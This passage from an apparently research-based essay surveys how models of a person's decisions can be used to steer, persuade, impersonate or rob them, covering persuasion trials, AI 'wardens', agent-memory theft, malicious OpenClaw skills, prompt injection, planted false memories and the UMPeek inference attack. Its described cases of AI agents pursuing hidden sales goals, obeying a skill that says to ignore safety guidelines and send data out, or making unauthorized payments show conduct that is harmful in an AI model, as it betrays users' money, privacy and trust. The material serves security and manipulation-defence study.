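Choosing the offer with the highest predicted probability tends to select for the model's mistakes. Among forty thousand versions of an offer, some score well because Ines would like them, and others because the model overestimates how much she would like them. For example, she may never have received an offer at four in the morning, and the model may wrongly predict that she would love one. The more versions the shop tries, the more likely it is that the top one scored highest because of such an error.

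Dezfouli and colleagues call this problem covariate shift. The adversary pushes the copy into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where the copy has little data to base its predictions on. In the squares game, the adversary moved the copy to the target 76.4% of the time, but real people 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

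A copy can also lack weaknesses that the person has, as the twins did in the default-option experiment by Peng and colleagues. A shop that tested such a twin for Ines's weak points might conclude that a pre-ticked box for an extended warranty has no effect on her, when she would leave it ticked.

How much this matters depends on what the model of the person learned from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained versions of one small AI assistant against different simulated users, then tested them with 283 real people. In one version, the simulated user was an AI model instructed to act like a person. The assistant learned to score well with it, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had itself been trained on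 real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Using a larger AI model improved the simulator trained on real messages but not the one that relied on instructions.

Customers simulated by AI models are unusually agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the agents' errors.

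Neither study involved an adversary or a copy of one particular person. Still, they suggest that a shop would gain little by telling a chatbot to "act like Ines" but could gain much more from a long record of what she has said and done, such as the one her agent keeps.

The laboratory games differ greatly from ordinary life. Players had no reason to care which square they clicked, they played for a cent at a time, and the adversary controlled every reward they saw. Ines can close the page, call her sister or buy from someone else. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, which estimated an average effect close to zero after correcting for unpublished failed studies. But the rules of the squares game also limited the adversary by making it reward both sides equally, while a real shop can change the price, the timing and the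 wording all at once.

A stolen copy of Ines's model will also become less accurate with time, because people change. If the refurbished machine floods her kitchen, she may never buy one again, and she may learn to ignore countdown timers after seeing three of them reset. An investor who lost everything in the last round of one game would probably be more careful in a second. But Ines's general habits may last longer than her opinion of a particular shop.

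A company that deals with Ines every day can keep its copy of her up to date. Dezfouli and colleagues describe how researchers could do this in experiments by trying the adversary on people, adding their reactions to the training data, retraining the copy and repeating the cycle. They expect that people would often end up behaving as intended. Repeating the cycle would also correct many of the errors that the adversary's search exposes, so these limits protect Ines better against a stranger with one chance than against a service she uses every day.

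### Using the model to protect the person

The same calculation can also help Ines. Suppose her agent ran each offer through the model twice, once as it arrived and once without the countdown timer and the late hour. If she would probably accept the first version and refuse the second, the difference would come from the pressure, since the machine and the price were the same. The agent could warn her, or hold the message until morning. It could also look for the conditions in which she is easiest to steer and suggest that she avoid large purchases then.

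In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen gives screening messages as one of the main reasons to build a digital twin. When phoning a great-aunt, Branwen kept reaching a full voicemail box, which the great-aunt had let fill up on purpose because she no longer trusted herself to recognize phone scams. Her daughter now screened her calls. Branwen expects to need similar help within a few years, as AI-generated deception improves, and proposes that the twin check every incoming message.

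An agent with that job has considerable power to steer its user because it decides what the user sees. Branwen proposes a principle of "mental sovereignty", under which designers must not build the twin to manipulate, control or guide its user in any way that does not come from the user. The essay gives no method for checking whether a twin complies with this principle.

In one experiment, a second AI helped people resist manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions in conversation with an AI, such as whom to hire, which fund to invest in and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. Some participants had a "warden", another AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block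 anything. The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it, even though the warden ran on an older and weaker model.

The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the manipulative AI's success by 45 percentage points. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance. When the AI was honest, however, people with a warden followed its good advice less often, by 8.6 points on average. The warden sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering, and it made some investors suspicious of sound advice about expected returns.

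This warden used only the conversation, with no user model, so a defence can be useful without storing how its user decides. A model of Ines might reduce the false alarms by helping the warden distinguish advice that suits her from pressure she is susceptible to, but the experiment did not test this.

Steering may also leave traces in a person's behaviour. George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to the log of each user's choices and calculating where the user's preference would settle if rewards stopped. In the squares game, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under an adversary, on a scale where zero means no preference. An auditor could flag users whose resting point had moved outside the normal range, which would catch steering that looks innocent in any single message. However, the auditor would first need to establish the normal range for shopping or news, where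 people's preferences shift for many legitimate reasons.

Dezfouli, then at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the implications of the original experiments "potentially quite staggering" but similarly said they would help people detect and avoid patterns that others could misuse (CSIRO, 2021). The measurements that George and colleagues propose could also help an auditor find the people who most need protection.

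## Whether personal knowledge makes AI persuasion stronger

AI models are already good at persuading strangers, so a shop that wants Ines to buy the refurbished washing machine may not need a model of how she decides. Researchers have run randomized trials to test whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, giving the AI information about some of the people it tries to persuade but not others.

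### What a better framing is worth

Suppose the shop can frame the machine as a bestseller, a bargain, good for the environment, or a low-risk purchase with a full guarantee. The bestseller framing works best on most people and would persuade Ines 20% of the time. The low-risk framing works best on her and would persuade her 35% of the time.

A perfect model of Ines would therefore add 15 percentage points. An imperfect one might find her best framing half the time and otherwise pick one that averages 15%. The shop's chance of persuading her would then be

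0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 15% = 25%,

which is only 5 points better than using the bestseller framing on everyone. If the model found her best framing just a quarter of the time, the advantage would disappear, and with a worse model the shop would lose sales by personalizing. A model that recognized when it was unsure could fall back on the bestseller framing in those cases and reach 27.5%.

With a million customers like Ines, a gain of 5 percentage points would mean 50,000 more sales. But a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 25%, and many trials of personalized persuasion are much smaller.

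### Debates and political opinions

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They had 820 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

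With the personal data, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of increasing people's agreement with its side than human opponents without the data. This figure combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than the humans', a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the data alone raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%, but with 150 debates in each group, the margin of error is wide. The same data did not detectably help human debaters.

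The published version of the study (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) had 900 participants and put the increase at 81.2%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). This figure is an increase in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. It would raise a probability of 50% to about 64%.

A far larger set of experiments found much less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. They tried three ways of using personal information:

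- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant had written for it, into the AI model's instructions.
- They trained AI models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They trained a second model to use all of this information to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies.

Personalization moved people an extra 0.43 points on average, a small but statistically significant effect, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. The average AI conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalization accounts for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the AI to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Using a second model to choose the replies, with or without personal data, added 2.32 points for open-source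 models but only 0.63 points for commercial ones.

A missing comparison group can make personalization look more important than it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) in which chatbots discussed politics with voters. Personalization looked like the most effective strategy in the first three experiments, where everyone received personalized answers. In a fourth, some people received non-personalized answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

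### Donations, advertisements and everyday decisions

People choosing how to spend money might respond differently from people arguing about politics. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each person read six social media posts, some by GPT-4.5 and some by human writers. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, left-leaning, non-religious women.

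In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did no better than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts did better than generic ones. This resembles the framing example, where a good match helps a little and a bad one can be worse than no tailoring.

Tailoring can backfire even when the information is correct. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them through analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so.

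With a neutral tone, tailoring reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Adding praise and emojis to the tailored version restored the effect but did not raise it above the plain version's. Among people who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version, but the differences between versions were not detectable. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments or revealed an intention to persuade. An adversary using Ines's user model would have no reason to tell her about it.

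Results from advertising are more favourable but harder to interpret. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT's personalized messages about subjects such as exercise and charity had more influence than generic ones. In Dalmiere and colleagues' own trial, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. The texts GPT-4 personalized for each reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, which shows that personalization alone isn't enough to make a text persuasive. The effect of personalization can't be measured from this trial because it had no unpersonalized AI text for comparison.

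*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written advertisements with human-written ones. When both matched the reader's personality, 400 participants chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When the advertisements used general principles, such as appeals to authority or popularity, 800 participants chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. These results don't show that general principles work better than personalization, because neither experiment compared personalized AI advertisements with generic AI ones. The experiments also differed in other ways, since the general advertisements had AI-made images and were tested later.

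### Fuller profiles and simulated people

The profiles in these trials contained much less than a personal agent would know. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller profiles, but on simulated people. Ten AI models tried to persuade a "client" played by another AI model, which followed a written profile of someone's personality, speaking style and other traits. An AI judge scored the effect from 1 to 9.

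The persuaders' effect scores rose by 18.24% on average when they could read the client's profile before a debate and had instructions to plan around it. Inaccurate profiles made little difference, which suggests that the gain depended on correct information.

This result probably overstates what a user model could do. The persuader read the same profile that determined how the simulated client would respond, while a record of Ines's past choices doesn't determine her next one. Han and colleagues also had five volunteers hold 50 conversations with one of the persuaders and compared these with conversations with simulated versions of the same volunteers. The effect scores had a correlation of 0.45, so the simulations resembled the volunteers only moderately.

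*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated people profiles such as "anxious", "gullible" or "conflict-averse". When AI models knew the profile, they adapted their tactics to the person's weaknesses and used unethical tactics more heavily, even when the goal was harmless. The study did not test how well these tactics would work on real people.

### Why the results differ

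| Trial | Sample | What the AI knew | Comparison | Effect of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 820 people | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without them | Odds about 50% higher, very uncertain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political conversations | 76,977 people | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | AI without them | +0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues, donation posts | 658 and 642 people | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | A gain in one experiment of two |
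| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | 407 people | Work or studies, hobbies | Same arguments, neutral tone | About 7 points less persuasive |
| Han and colleagues, simulated debates | Ten AI models | Full profile | Same models without it | Effect score 18.24% higher |

One explanation is that most of the personal data was too limited. Ines's age and education reveal little about which argument would persuade her, and digital twins given only demographics were poor at telling people apart. Yazan and colleagues cite a similar argument by Teeny and Matz, who think that tailoring to a trait should work only if that trait matters to the person. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in which an AI matched its explanations to the criteria that users themselves applied to a decision. People agreed with its advice more often in two of three tasks. This is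 the closest of these findings to a test of a decision-process model, because the AI adapted the content of its argument to how people decided.

Limited personal data can't fully explain why personalization adds so little. In the large political experiments, the AI had each participant's opinion and the reasons for it, the information a human debater would want, yet this added less than a point to its persuasive effect.

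Personalization may add unusually little to political persuasion. In those experiments, the AI models that supplied the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive, and a fact that is new to one person is often new to others. People also tend to have political opinions before the conversation begins, and Yazan and colleagues report that Salvi and colleagues found personalization worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones. Ines, by contrast, has no opinion about this particular washing machine until the shop shows it to her.

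The strategies that change people's opinions may also differ from those that get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and donate money. In one of the two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

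A small effect of personalization on opinions is therefore weak evidence about its effect on purchases. Personal touches can also change feelings without changing actions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

The eight strategies also raised the signing rate by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Framing may hardly matter when the goal is action. It may also be that different strategies work on different people and the differences cancel out in the average, in which case a user model would help most. The most effective strategy let the AI combine all the others and choose among them as the conversation went on.

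In trials that use conversations, the comparison AI starts with no profile but can learn about people from their replies, so stored knowledge may add little to a ten-minute debate. It would matter more for a single message, when the AI has no replies to learn from, and over a long relationship. An agent that had dealt with a user for two years could remember which arguments had worked on them before. The trials measured one meeting or a few messages, so they could not show whether that kind of memory makes persuasion stronger.

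### The objection from generic persuasion

AI may not need a user model to manipulate people if it can persuade almost anyone without knowing them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence because its trial involved shopping. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

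The readers were new to the chatbot, and its goal was to get them to choose any sponsored book. One of its tactics was to make the other books less appealing by describing them briefly and flatly or adding warnings. Readers chose sponsored books more often when it did this, and also when it personalized its descriptions, though the link with personalization was weaker. The chatbot chose its tactics in each conversation, so these links don't show whether the tactics caused the readers' choices. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to each reader's preferences, which might have a larger effect.

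AI agents may also not need elaborate psychological tactics to persuade people. In an experiment with 233 people facing hypothetical financial and emotional decisions, some agents had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. The odds that people would rate that option above the best one were more than five times as high with these agents as with a neutral agent. Giving the agents established psychological tactics did not clearly make them more effective overall.

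Generic AI persuasion can even beat human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further, and this advantage held in nearly all the demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. In a separate test, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage over the debaters seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since it vanished against coached debaters when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

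This evidence is a good reason to doubt that a persuader needs to know Ines well. Protecting her user model would not protect her from a shop's chatbot that has no information about her. But it would go too far to conclude that her user model would add nothing.

No known trial has yet given an AI someone's real chat history, a personal agent's memory, or a full model of how that person makes decisions. The closest work covers only parts of the problem. For example, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that breaks a persuader's message into separate claims, updates an estimate of the listener's beliefs after each one, and then writes the listener's reply. In the accompanying trial of 171 people, AI conversations were more persuasive than neutral ones. A persuader could use such a simulator to rehearse arguments before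 using them on a particular person, but the trial did not measure how much that would help.

The objection also covers only part of what an adversary can do. Most of these trials personalized only the words, whereas a shop with Ines's user model could also choose the price, the product and the timing. It would get her attention more easily, too. The participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and the petition study suggests that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but a service that Ines opens every day already has her attention.

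### The pull towards the majority

An AI that knows nothing about its user still influences that user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that ordinary training pushes everyone towards the preferences of a majority. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring program learns which answers they tend to prefer, and the AI model learns to write answers that score well. If 60% of these people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. The people who do the comparing are also disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so the model may learn preferences that only a minority of its users share.

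The same could happen with advice. If most of these people preferred answers that recommended new appliances, a general assistant might discourage Ines from buying the refurbished machine, even though it suits her budget and the guarantee covers the risk she cares about. The assistant would also push millions of other users toward new appliances. An agent that modeled how Ines weighs price and risk could correct for this bias.

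This is a serious argument against treating an agent without a user model as neutral. But Gârbacea's paper is a position paper and does not measure how much such a push changes what people do. The push also differs from manipulation by an adversary because it isn't aimed at one person's weak points. Gârbacea accepts that personalization has its own risks, including psychological manipulation, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which a system adapts to each user but keeps the same safety limits for everyone. Under such limits, Ines's agent could learn that she values a good guarantee, but it could not use her panic before a deadline to sell her a worse machine.

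## Theft of the stored model

In the trials of personalized persuasion on real people, the AI had at most about a dozen facts about each person. A thief who copied the memory of Ines's agent would have far more facts about her. Ines might not notice the theft, because the original files would still be there and the agent would keep working.

A thief can get the model through a breach at a company that handles the data, malware on the user's computer, a malicious add-on, or instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Other attackers can infer parts of the model without breaking in, or use a forged legal request to trick a provider into handing it over.

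### Breaches at a provider

A company that runs an AI model usually has to read each request to process it, and often keeps a copy in its logs. An attacker who breaks into the company's systems can therefore take data about thousands of people at once.

In November 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, and took transcripts of chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a program for notes and office work. The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). The transcripts contained everything users had typed, but most had no author's name or workspace number, so a thief would struggle to gather one person's records and work out from them how that person decides. Notion began notifying affected customers on November 9, a week after Fireworks first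 told its partners about the break-in.

An earlier breach exposed less. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The data identified some users of OpenAI's developer platform, but OpenAI (2025) said the data included no chats, passwords or payment details.

302.ai, which gives its customers access to many companies' AI models, exposed data closer to a profile when it left 17.6 million files in online storage that anyone could open, according to Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files*. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses, and over 26,000 archives containing conversation summaries. With the summaries, a thief would have much less to read. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai, and Cybernews' researchers had no evidence that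 anyone had misused them.

HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, looked for leaks of this kind by sending AI services nearly two million requests between July and November 2026. Each request contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or a private web address. At least three companies that host AI models showed signs of compromise, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026). Strangers tried to use some of the fake passwords, in several cases within hours.

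Moore's requests contained no real person's data. But if Ines ran OpenClaw with a model on one of the compromised hosts, OpenClaw would send the model its file about her, and that file could leak in the same way as the fake passwords.

### Malware on the user's computer

Keeping the agent's files on a home computer protects them from a breach of the provider's storage, but not from infostealers, which are malware that copies passwords and files and sends them to a criminal. A program running under Ines's account can usually open any file she can. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text, without the encryption that browsers use for saved passwords.

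Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026), published in January when OpenClaw still had that name, warned that infostealers would start targeting these files. It called this "Cognitive Context Theft" and described the memory file as a psychological dossier. Hudson Rock sells protection against infostealers, so it had a commercial reason to issue the warning, but by February it had found a real case, which The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

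The malware copied one victim's access token, private cryptographic key and memory files, along with a file describing the OpenClaw agent's character and limits. It took them because it copied files and folders that looked sensitive. Its makers had not written it to target OpenClaw.

Hudson Rock thought the memory files "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events. It inferred this from the agent's instructions, which encouraged the agent to read, organize and learn freely, so the report doesn't establish what the files contained. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenClaw's main memory file generally holds learned facts, the owner's preferences and behavioral patterns. The victim therefore probably lost records and a preference profile. If the file also described behavioral patterns, this theft came closer to the theft of a decision-process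 model than any of the provider breaches did.

Other infostealers steal access to accounts. In October, Coker (2026) reported in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that new versions of the Aoki infostealer copy access tokens for AI coding assistants and login cookies for ChatGPT and Claude. A login cookie can let a thief into an account without the password. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Warning*, described thieves using stolen Claude sessions to consume victims' paid allowances.

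These thieves seem to want computing time they can use or resell. But someone who gets into an account this way may also be able to read its past chats and saved memories. On ChatGPT, that could include the memory summary page, which is already a profile of the user's preferences.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can install "skills", packages of instructions and programs that let the agent do a new task. A skill runs with the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can access anything the agent can, including the user model.

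In early 2026, Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for the technology company Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. Someone had inflated its ranking to make it the top skill in the public collection. The skill told the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and send data to a server that the skill's author controlled, without asking the user, who saw no sign of the transfer. Chang and colleagues don't specify what data the skill sent, so their test shows how a skill could steal a user model, but not that anyone's model was stolen.

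The collection later began scanning skills for malware, but Unit 42 (2026), a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills between February and May. Two of them installed infostealers on Macs. One of those two, disguised as an assistant for financial traders, had passed an automated check.

Most known thefts through skills have been about money. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, lists card numbers, LinkedIn logins and cryptocurrency wallets among the things they can take. A skill that copies a whole folder to find a wallet key will also copy any agent memory stored there, as the infostealer did in February.

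### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection needs no malware. An AI model receives both its user's request and the web page it is reading as text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. If Ines's agent reads a product page that contains a hidden request for her shopping habits, it might look them up and send them to the attacker.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists three abilities that make this theft possible: the agent can read private data, take in content from strangers, and send messages out. A personal agent needs all three to do its job. Memory adds a fourth problem, because the agent can save part of a hidden instruction and act on it days later.

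Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, tested OpenClaw against such attacks using planted secrets and simulated websites. They found critical weaknesses in how it handled requests, used tools and retrieved memories. These attacks expose whatever the agent can put into a message, which for OpenClaw includes its text files. An agent could less easily send out a digital twin's trained weights, but an attacker might get the twin to answer questions about its owner.

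### A password, an archive and a model

Suppose a thief steals Ines's password for an appliance shop, ten years of her messages, and a model of how she makes decisions.

The password works only because the shop's server accepts it. Once Ines changes it, the thief's copy is useless.

She can't change her old messages, but the thief still has to work out what they reveal. Her sister's influence on her shopping might be visible in only a few dozen messages among many thousands. A criminal would once have had to read them all, which was rarely worth the time when the victim was an ordinary person. AI has made this much less work. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes malware that has an AI model rank its victims' assets by value. A thief could instead ask the same AI model about a person's habits.

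A thief who steals the decision-process model can skip this work and ask whether Ines would accept a certain offer on a certain night, then try thousands of variations. The answers may also be better than those from the archive. In the study of recorded conversations, condensed rules about each person gave better predictions than raw transcripts.

Nobody can cancel the stolen model, because it works without a server accepting it. Ines can delete her own copy and switch to another agent, but the thief's copy will keep predicting her choices as long as she makes them the same way. To make it useless, she would have to find out which habits it had captured and change them. Finding out is easier with readable files than with trained weights, although readable files are also the easiest to steal. She could open her own copy, see that it mentions her haste before deadlines, and tell her new agent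 never to buy anything expensive in the two days before a deadline without a second opinion.

Some of what the thief knows will go out of date as the user's goals and preferences change, as Talebirad and colleagues point out. Information about her parents' visit is useless to a seller once the visit is over, but the estimate that she will pay 15% extra to avoid a return could stay accurate for years.

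### Copying the model and controlling the agent

A thief who has only copied the model still has to contact Ines with an offer or a message, whereas someone who controls her agent can spend her money, write to her sister and decide which washing machines she sees.

The thief in the February case may have been able to do both. According to Hudson Rock, the stolen token would let the thief connect to the agent remotely if the victim's computer accepted connections from the internet. The victim could shut the thief out by replacing the token and keys, but the thief would still have the memory files.

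An attacker can also gain control by changing the user model. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested this by connecting OpenClaw to working Gmail and payment accounts and trying to make it do 12 harmful things, such as leaking private data or losing its owner's money. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Across four AI models, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against an untouched agent and 74.4% of the time against one with planted false memories. One kind of false memory made an unauthorized payment look routine by describing an invented business habit.

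Tampering with the stored model is especially dangerous for agents that predict their users well enough to stop asking them questions. If Ines's agent checks with her only when a purchase seems out of character, an attacker who can edit its model of her can avoid the check. The researchers also told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but at most 13.2% of legitimate updates got through, so the agents had largely stopped learning about their users.

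At the Black Hat security conference in 2023, Ben Sawyer, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, and the security researcher Matthew Canham warned that digital assistants could become "evil twins" that exploit what they know about a person. They argued that people want to believe AI models have their best interests in mind, as reported in SC Media's *AI 'evil twins' may already be manipulating human nature*. If people are so ready to trust these assistants, a user may not notice when one starts serving someone else.

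Sawyer and Canham (2025) returned to the subject two years later in *Evil Digital Twin, Too*. They warned that a twin used to predict someone's decisions may also change those decisions, and that companies often collect the data for such twins with little awareness or consent from the user. Their talks present an argument and examples but don't measure how often users fail to notice.

One skill that Unit 42 found, called money-radar, shows how such a change of loyalty can look to the user. It offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before the agent answered any question, the skill made it fetch a list of about 60 products with links that could earn the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the user's agent would present the new products as its own advice.

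Money-radar did not need a user model. With one, its publisher could have picked the product each user was most likely to accept and avoided suggestions that would have made them suspicious. If Ines's agent overpaid for an adequate washing machine two days before her parents arrived, the purchase would look like one she might have made herself.

### Impersonation

A thief can also use a stolen model to impersonate its owner in messages to people who trust the owner. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) argues that this has become cheap. It cites an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who fine-tuned small AI models on about 75 of a person's emails. Human judges rated more than half of the models' emails as genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. The training takes a few hours on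 a graphics card that costs about $1,200.

In the test with one volunteer's private messages, close friends were harder to fool than strangers. But a decision-process model would help an impostor choose what to ask for as well as how to phrase it. Ines's sister might ignore a well-written request for €2,000 but believe a message on a Thursday night asking for €200 towards a washing machine that has to arrive before Saturday. If the thief also controlled the agent, they could send the message from Ines's own account.

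## Inferring the model from the agent's behavior

A shop with no access to Ines's files can still learn about her by dealing with her agent. If the agent looks only at quiet machines, skips every listing without a guarantee and pays extra for Thursday delivery, the shop can guess that she dislikes noise, worries about faults and has a deadline. Securing the files doesn't prevent this, because an agent that uses a user model has to act on it where others can see.

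*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) calls this behavioral leakage. It uses "compositional leakage" for cases where several harmless-looking pieces of information reveal something in combination. For example, a calendar entry, an old conversation and a few recommendations might together show that someone is having medical treatment.

### How an outsider tests a guess

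*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that recovers parts of a user model from an agent's choices. The paper assumes that the attacker has a normal reason to deal with the agent, as a colleague or a service provider would. The attacker can send the agent ordinary requests and see its answers and visible actions. They start out knowing nothing about the user, have no access to the user's account or the agent's memory, and may not ask the agent what it remembers.

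UMPeek looks for choices that the request left to the agent. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests vegetarian places and leaves out those that serve mostly meat. The user model may record that the user is vegetarian, but the agent could have had another reason, such as which restaurants are nearby.

UMPeek first repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice again. It then tests the guess in a different situation, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian order supports the guess, and an order of mostly meat counts against it. An order for meat would not be evidence if the attacker had asked for meat.

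After each answer, UMPeek picks the request most likely to settle the remaining guesses. At the end, it keeps a claim only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it. A guess based on a single recommendation needs further support, and if two incompatible explanations still fit, UMPeek drops both. It also doesn't infer whether the user avoids meat for health or ethical reasons.

UMPeek's checks don't compare the agent with one that works for someone else, so if the underlying AI model recommends vegetarian food to everyone, that tendency could be mistaken for a fact about the user.

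### What UMPeek recovered

Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, everyday tasks, tool use, and questions about long conversations. They ran each benchmark with three kinds of user model, built by different memory programs, totaling 48,969 tests. The attacker could send up to 16 follow-up requests in each test.

They scored recovery as

F1 = 2m / (r + s),

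where r is the number of facts and preferences in the reference list for that test, s is the number of claims the attacker makes, and m is the number of claims that match. If the list held four facts about Ines and the attacker made six claims, three of them correct, the score would be 6/10, or 0.6.

UMPeek scored 0.619 on average, more than six times the 0.100 scored by the best of seven rival attacks. It scored between 0.467 and 0.817 on every combination of benchmark and user model, so none of the three ways of storing the information prevented the attack.

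The comparison with rival methods somewhat overstates UMPeek's advantage, because several of them were built to extract stored text or hidden instructions, which were inaccessible in this setting. A comparison with a simpler version of UMPeek is more informative. On a smaller sample, sending a fixed list of requests scored 0.281, while choosing each request based on the earlier answers scored 0.651 with about the same number of requests. On average, about 63% of the claims that the full version kept were correct.

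UMPeek was much worse at predicting what the agent would do next than at recovering claims about the user. Li and colleagues used the recovered claims to predict personalized choices in three new tasks per test. The average score was 0.289 out of 1, compared with 0.147 for the best competing method. On the multiple-choice benchmark, UMPeek scored only about 0.08. An attacker can correctly learn that Ines likes quiet appliances and still not know which machine her agent will pick.

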